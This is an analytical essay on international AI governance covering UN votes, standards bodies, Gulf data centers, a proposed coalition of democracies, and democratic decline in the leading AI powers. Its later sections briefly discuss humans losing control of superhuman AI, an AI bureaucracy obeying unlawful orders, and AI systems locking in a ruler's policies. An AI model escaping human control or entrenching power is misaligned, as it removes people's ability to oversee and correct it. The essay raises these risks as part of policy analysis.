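The disagreement was less about rights than the list of sponsors suggests. The text has a clause, quoted by Kommersant, saying that human rights must be respected and protected throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Assembly had used almost the same words in its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in 2024 (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and the EU said the text was an attempt to influence another UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Mexico voted for the text but asked states to respect the tasks the Assembly had already given the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

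None of these resolutions binds an AI company or a government. Votes like these can shape later negotiations, but seven more or fewer democracies would not have changed any of the outcomes.

### Standards, suppliers and data centers

Technical standards can have more effect than resolutions, because buyers write them into contracts. In the International Organization for Standardization, each country has one vote, and a draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. But companies supply most of the engineers who write the drafts, and poor countries, democratic or not, often send nobody.

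The main worry about authoritarian influence concerns the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards to the agency. Developing countries often adopt its standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. A poor democracy with few engineers would have the same reason to adopt them as a poor autocracy, though its courts and newspapers might object to how the police used facial recognition.

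Autocracies don't necessarily support an authoritarian candidate to run the agency either. In 2022, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 in a secret ballot. Even if all 25 votes came from autocracies, most autocracies did not vote for the Russian. The election took place seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so a Chinese candidate might have done better.

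A country's type of government only loosely predicts whether it chooses American or Chinese AI. Press reports name ten members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and all but Brazil are autocracies. But the United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, chose American chips. Price, security ties and US export rules also affect the choice, and rulers can censor American products by blocking whatever does not comply with their demands.

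Data centers in the Gulf give autocracies a more direct hold on advanced AI. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that they plan to expand to 5 gigawatts, the output of five large nuclear reactors. The host government could threaten to cut the power during a dispute. It could also seize the machines, which would be useful for years if they held copies of frontier models.

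Middle-class growth in poor countries has almost no bearing on this risk. The Gulf monarchies were authoritarian long before AI, and oil explains that better than a lack of office jobs. Stalled middle-class growth would matter more in a country like Malaysia, which has a fast-growing group of data centers in Johor and which V-Dem rates just above its threshold for democracy. Malaysia already holds competitive elections, so the danger there would be a loss of democracy.

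### Should democracies lead?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for leadership by democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain at least a temporary lead in powerful AI by securing the chip supply chain, building quickly and limiting rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries AI's benefits in return for their support. He hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

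Amodei's strongest argument is that AI does not favor freedom by itself. It could make surveillance and propaganda much cheaper, so the survival of free societies may depend on who leads in AI. In a 2025 essay on export controls, he added that AI can help build better AI, so a short lead might become a lasting one.

The coalition's power would depend on its supply of advanced chips, not on the number of democracies. Apart from the United States, the main suppliers of these chips and the machines that make them are Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all of which V-Dem classes as liberal democracies. Longer authoritarian rule in Ethiopia would not reduce that supply, but it would make Amodei's offer less attractive to the Ethiopian government, because a dictator who accepted it would be supporting a strategy to promote democracy. China, by contrast, describes its own aid as free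 of political conditions.

Membership would also be a problem. A coalition limited to countries that V-Dem rates as democracies would exclude India, Indonesia, Mexico, Ukraine and EU member Hungary, and would represent about 26% of the world's people. Adding India would raise that to about 44%. But a coalition that admitted India for its size and the UAE for its energy would find it harder to claim to stand for democracy.

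In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy itself, arguing that nobody knows how to control AI more capable than humans, so the country that wins the race could lose control of what it built. If he is right, Washington and Beijing share an interest in stopping the race, and a coalition designed to beat China would make an agreement to stop harder to reach. Amodei's reply, in essence, is that a lead gives democracies time to work on safety. But a rival close behind would pressure them to use that time to build instead.

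### A voice for every state

Supporters of inclusive bodies point to the countries now missing from AI governance. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants all states to be able to engage with AI's risks on an equal footing. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping the rules.

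This case is partly practical. Anyone can copy an open-weight model across a border, so if a safety rule applies in 75 countries, people can still run a model that breaks it in the other 118. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped to write. The case is also about fairness, because people in Lagos or Dhaka may lose work to systems whose makers they cannot vote out or sue.

Even if every state had a seat in an AI governance body, most people would be represented by the delegate of a ruler they could not freely choose, because about 74% of people live in autocracies. If stalled middle-class growth kept more countries authoritarian, a body with universal membership would still include every state, but it would have a weaker claim to speak for the people affected. China's support for this kind of body adds to the concern. In October 2026 it called for rules centered on the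 UN and more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI.

Formal equality also does little for a government that cannot pay for its delegates. Zambia abstained on the Russian text because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Paying for travel and technical staff would remove that obstacle, and no country would have to democratize first.

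Democracies could also win more votes by persuasion. After democracies lost the 2019 vote on cybercrime, the Council on Foreign Relations urged supporters of an open internet to become more inclusive and explain themselves better. The roll call supports this advice, because the 16 democracies that abstained and the 17 that voted yes were more obvious targets for persuasion than autocracies that might democratize in twenty years.

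### Two states and a few companies

Another view is that regime type in poor countries hardly matters as long as two states and a few companies hold the technology. Few writers say this outright, but it follows from a common argument about corporate power. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman, argued that AI companies hold so much power over AI that governance must include them alongside states. Bremmer and Suleyman still thought smaller countries mattered, because rules with gaps would fail.

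The distribution of computing power is the best evidence for this view. The United States has 72% of the world's total and China about 10%, so even if every low-income country became a democracy, the companies that train frontier models would still answer to the same two governments.

Two countries, Indonesia and Malaysia, blocked the chatbot Grok. V-Dem classifies Indonesia as narrowly authoritarian and Malaysia as narrowly democratic. Both have many users, which probably gave X more reason to respond than their forms of government did.

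But poor countries may have more influence together than this view suggests. A common position among African states could decide close votes and affect whether a treaty looks legitimate. Their governments also decide whether police use AI to track opponents, and a country can get this part of AI governance badly wrong without owning any frontier chips.

### Democratic decline in the leading AI powers

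If most of the power over AI is in the United States and China, political changes in those countries could matter more than new democracies elsewhere. The United States is already becoming less democratic. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, a level it last had in 1965. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 within a year. Nord and colleagues find that a similar decline in the early stages of autocratization took over four years in Hungary and about a decade in India and Turkey.

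Much of the fall comes from the score for Congress's ability to check the president, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest in over a century. The score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The president signed 225 executive orders during the year, while Congress passed 49 laws, mostly on minor matters. V-Dem updates its election scores only in election years, so the 2025 figures still reflect the free and fair election of 2024. The November 2026 midterms will affect the next report. V-Dem classes the United States as an electoral democracy but notes that it could still belong in the liberal category.

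Some scholars think V-Dem is too cautious. Steven Levitsky, a Harvard political scientist, already calls the American system a type of authoritarianism. Others, including the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, distrust the method. They argued in 2024 that countable signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, had changed little worldwide, so measures based on experts' judgments may show decline because the experts have become gloomier. V-Dem's researchers replied that such counts miss subtler damage, because a leader can hold regular elections while weakening the courts and the press.

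Some of the evidence about American democracy can be counted, such as the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, but how much that lowers a democracy score is a matter of judgment. The courts have also kept some power. When the Supreme Court struck down the president's tariffs in early 2026, he called the justices fools but then used a different law to impose new ones.

American policy on international AI rules changed in the same period. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, explaining that the resolution could lead to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In 2026 the United States called the UN's scientific panel "a significant overreach". Democratic decline may not be the cause, since voters in a healthy democracy could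 also have chosen a president who distrusts the UN. Weaker checks on the executive branch would matter more at home, for example if Congress could not find out how an agency was using AI to monitor citizens.

AI could also weaken democracy in the country that leads its development. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), Lazar and Cuéllar warn that AI agents could speed up white-collar job losses, which would feed populist anger, and could give a few companies unprecedented leverage over the state. An AI-run bureaucracy that obeyed every order would also let a leader avoid the officials who now refuse unlawful ones. Lazar and Cuéllar think agents could also help citizens detect manipulation and organize, if democracies support open access to the technology. By weakening American democracy, office job losses in the United States could affect AI governance more than similar losses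 in Egypt.

In China, AI may strengthen the leader against the rest of the elite. The political scientist José Kaire told an interviewer in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that new sources of wealth let dictators recruit allies who depend on them. Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology, while the state promotes AI companies that follow his priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. If AI wealth does work this way in China, growth in the industry would create a rich class with good reasons to keep Xi in power, much like the state-dependent professionals in Rosenfeld's surveys.

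Amodei's later writing accepts part of this objection. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. China's Communist Party comes first, but democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of AI companies and autocracies that host data centers. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. The case for the coalition therefore depends on its members enforcing these limits on themselves. In the United States, that would be the job of Congress and the courts, whose scores have fallen.

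If every autocracy outside China became a democracy, the share of the world's AI compute in democracies could rise by at most 18 percentage points, while it would fall by 72 points if the United States stopped being a democracy.

### If the rules are made to last

One argument for urgency is that the first lasting rules for AI might be almost permanent. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as people could keep an institution stable for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or disagree about what the founders meant. AI systems could store a founder's aims exactly, compare copies to catch errors, and enforce those aims. Amodei hopes for a benign version, in which a lead for democracies becomes an "eternal 1991", a lasting form of the moment when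 the Soviet Union collapsed.

If governments or companies settle such rules by about 2045, countries that democratize later would have no part in writing them. In Treisman's account, democratization most often starts when a long-serving ruler falls or dies. Lock-in could also deny a ruler's opponents that opening, for example if an AI system carried on a dictator's policies after his death.

Countries that gain an early advantage in international rules can keep it for decades, even when newer members change other rules. The UN had 51 founding members in 1945 and now has 193, but the same five seats still carry a veto. After decolonization, new members got the Security Council enlarged in 1965, but the vetoes remained. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

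Treisman estimates that income affects democratization mainly over 10 to 20 years, which makes this argument less alarming for a middle-class stall. A stall that began in 2027 would mostly affect transitions between 2047 and 2067. Most transitions before then depend on incomes that countries have already reached.

| When the lasting rules are set | If later governments can revise them | If nobody can revise them |
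|---|---|---|
| Before 2047 | The stall reduces the number of democracies that take part in revisions | The stall has little effect, because it has not yet changed which countries are democratic |
| Between 2047 and 2067 | The stall affects both the first version and the revisions | The stall has its largest effect |

The fear that democratization will come too late is therefore mostly about its normal pace, with or without AI's effect on jobs. Faster effects could still matter within the window, since surveillance could keep a ruler in power next year and frustrated graduates could remove one. Poorer democracies might also break down, although Treisman finds a significant effect of income on democracies' survival only over twenty years.

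The timing argument also rests on several assumptions:

- Someone will be able to set rules that last. No body can do this today, and governments have often revised their rules on new technologies.
- New democracies would want different rules. The African votes on cybercrime suggest that many would vote much as their authoritarian predecessors did.
- The countries that hold the technology would listen to them. Costa Rica and Ghana are democracies now, and neither has much influence over how companies train frontier models.
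- AI will not speed up democratization itself, for example by making poor countries richer or better educated faster than Treisman's historical data would predict.

China would be an exception to the third of these, since its companies make frontier models. If its income keeps growing, it could leave the income range where authoritarian rule is common at about the time the rules for AI might be set. AI is bringing China some factory work but taking entry-level office jobs from its graduates, so it is unclear whether AI makes political change there more or less likely.
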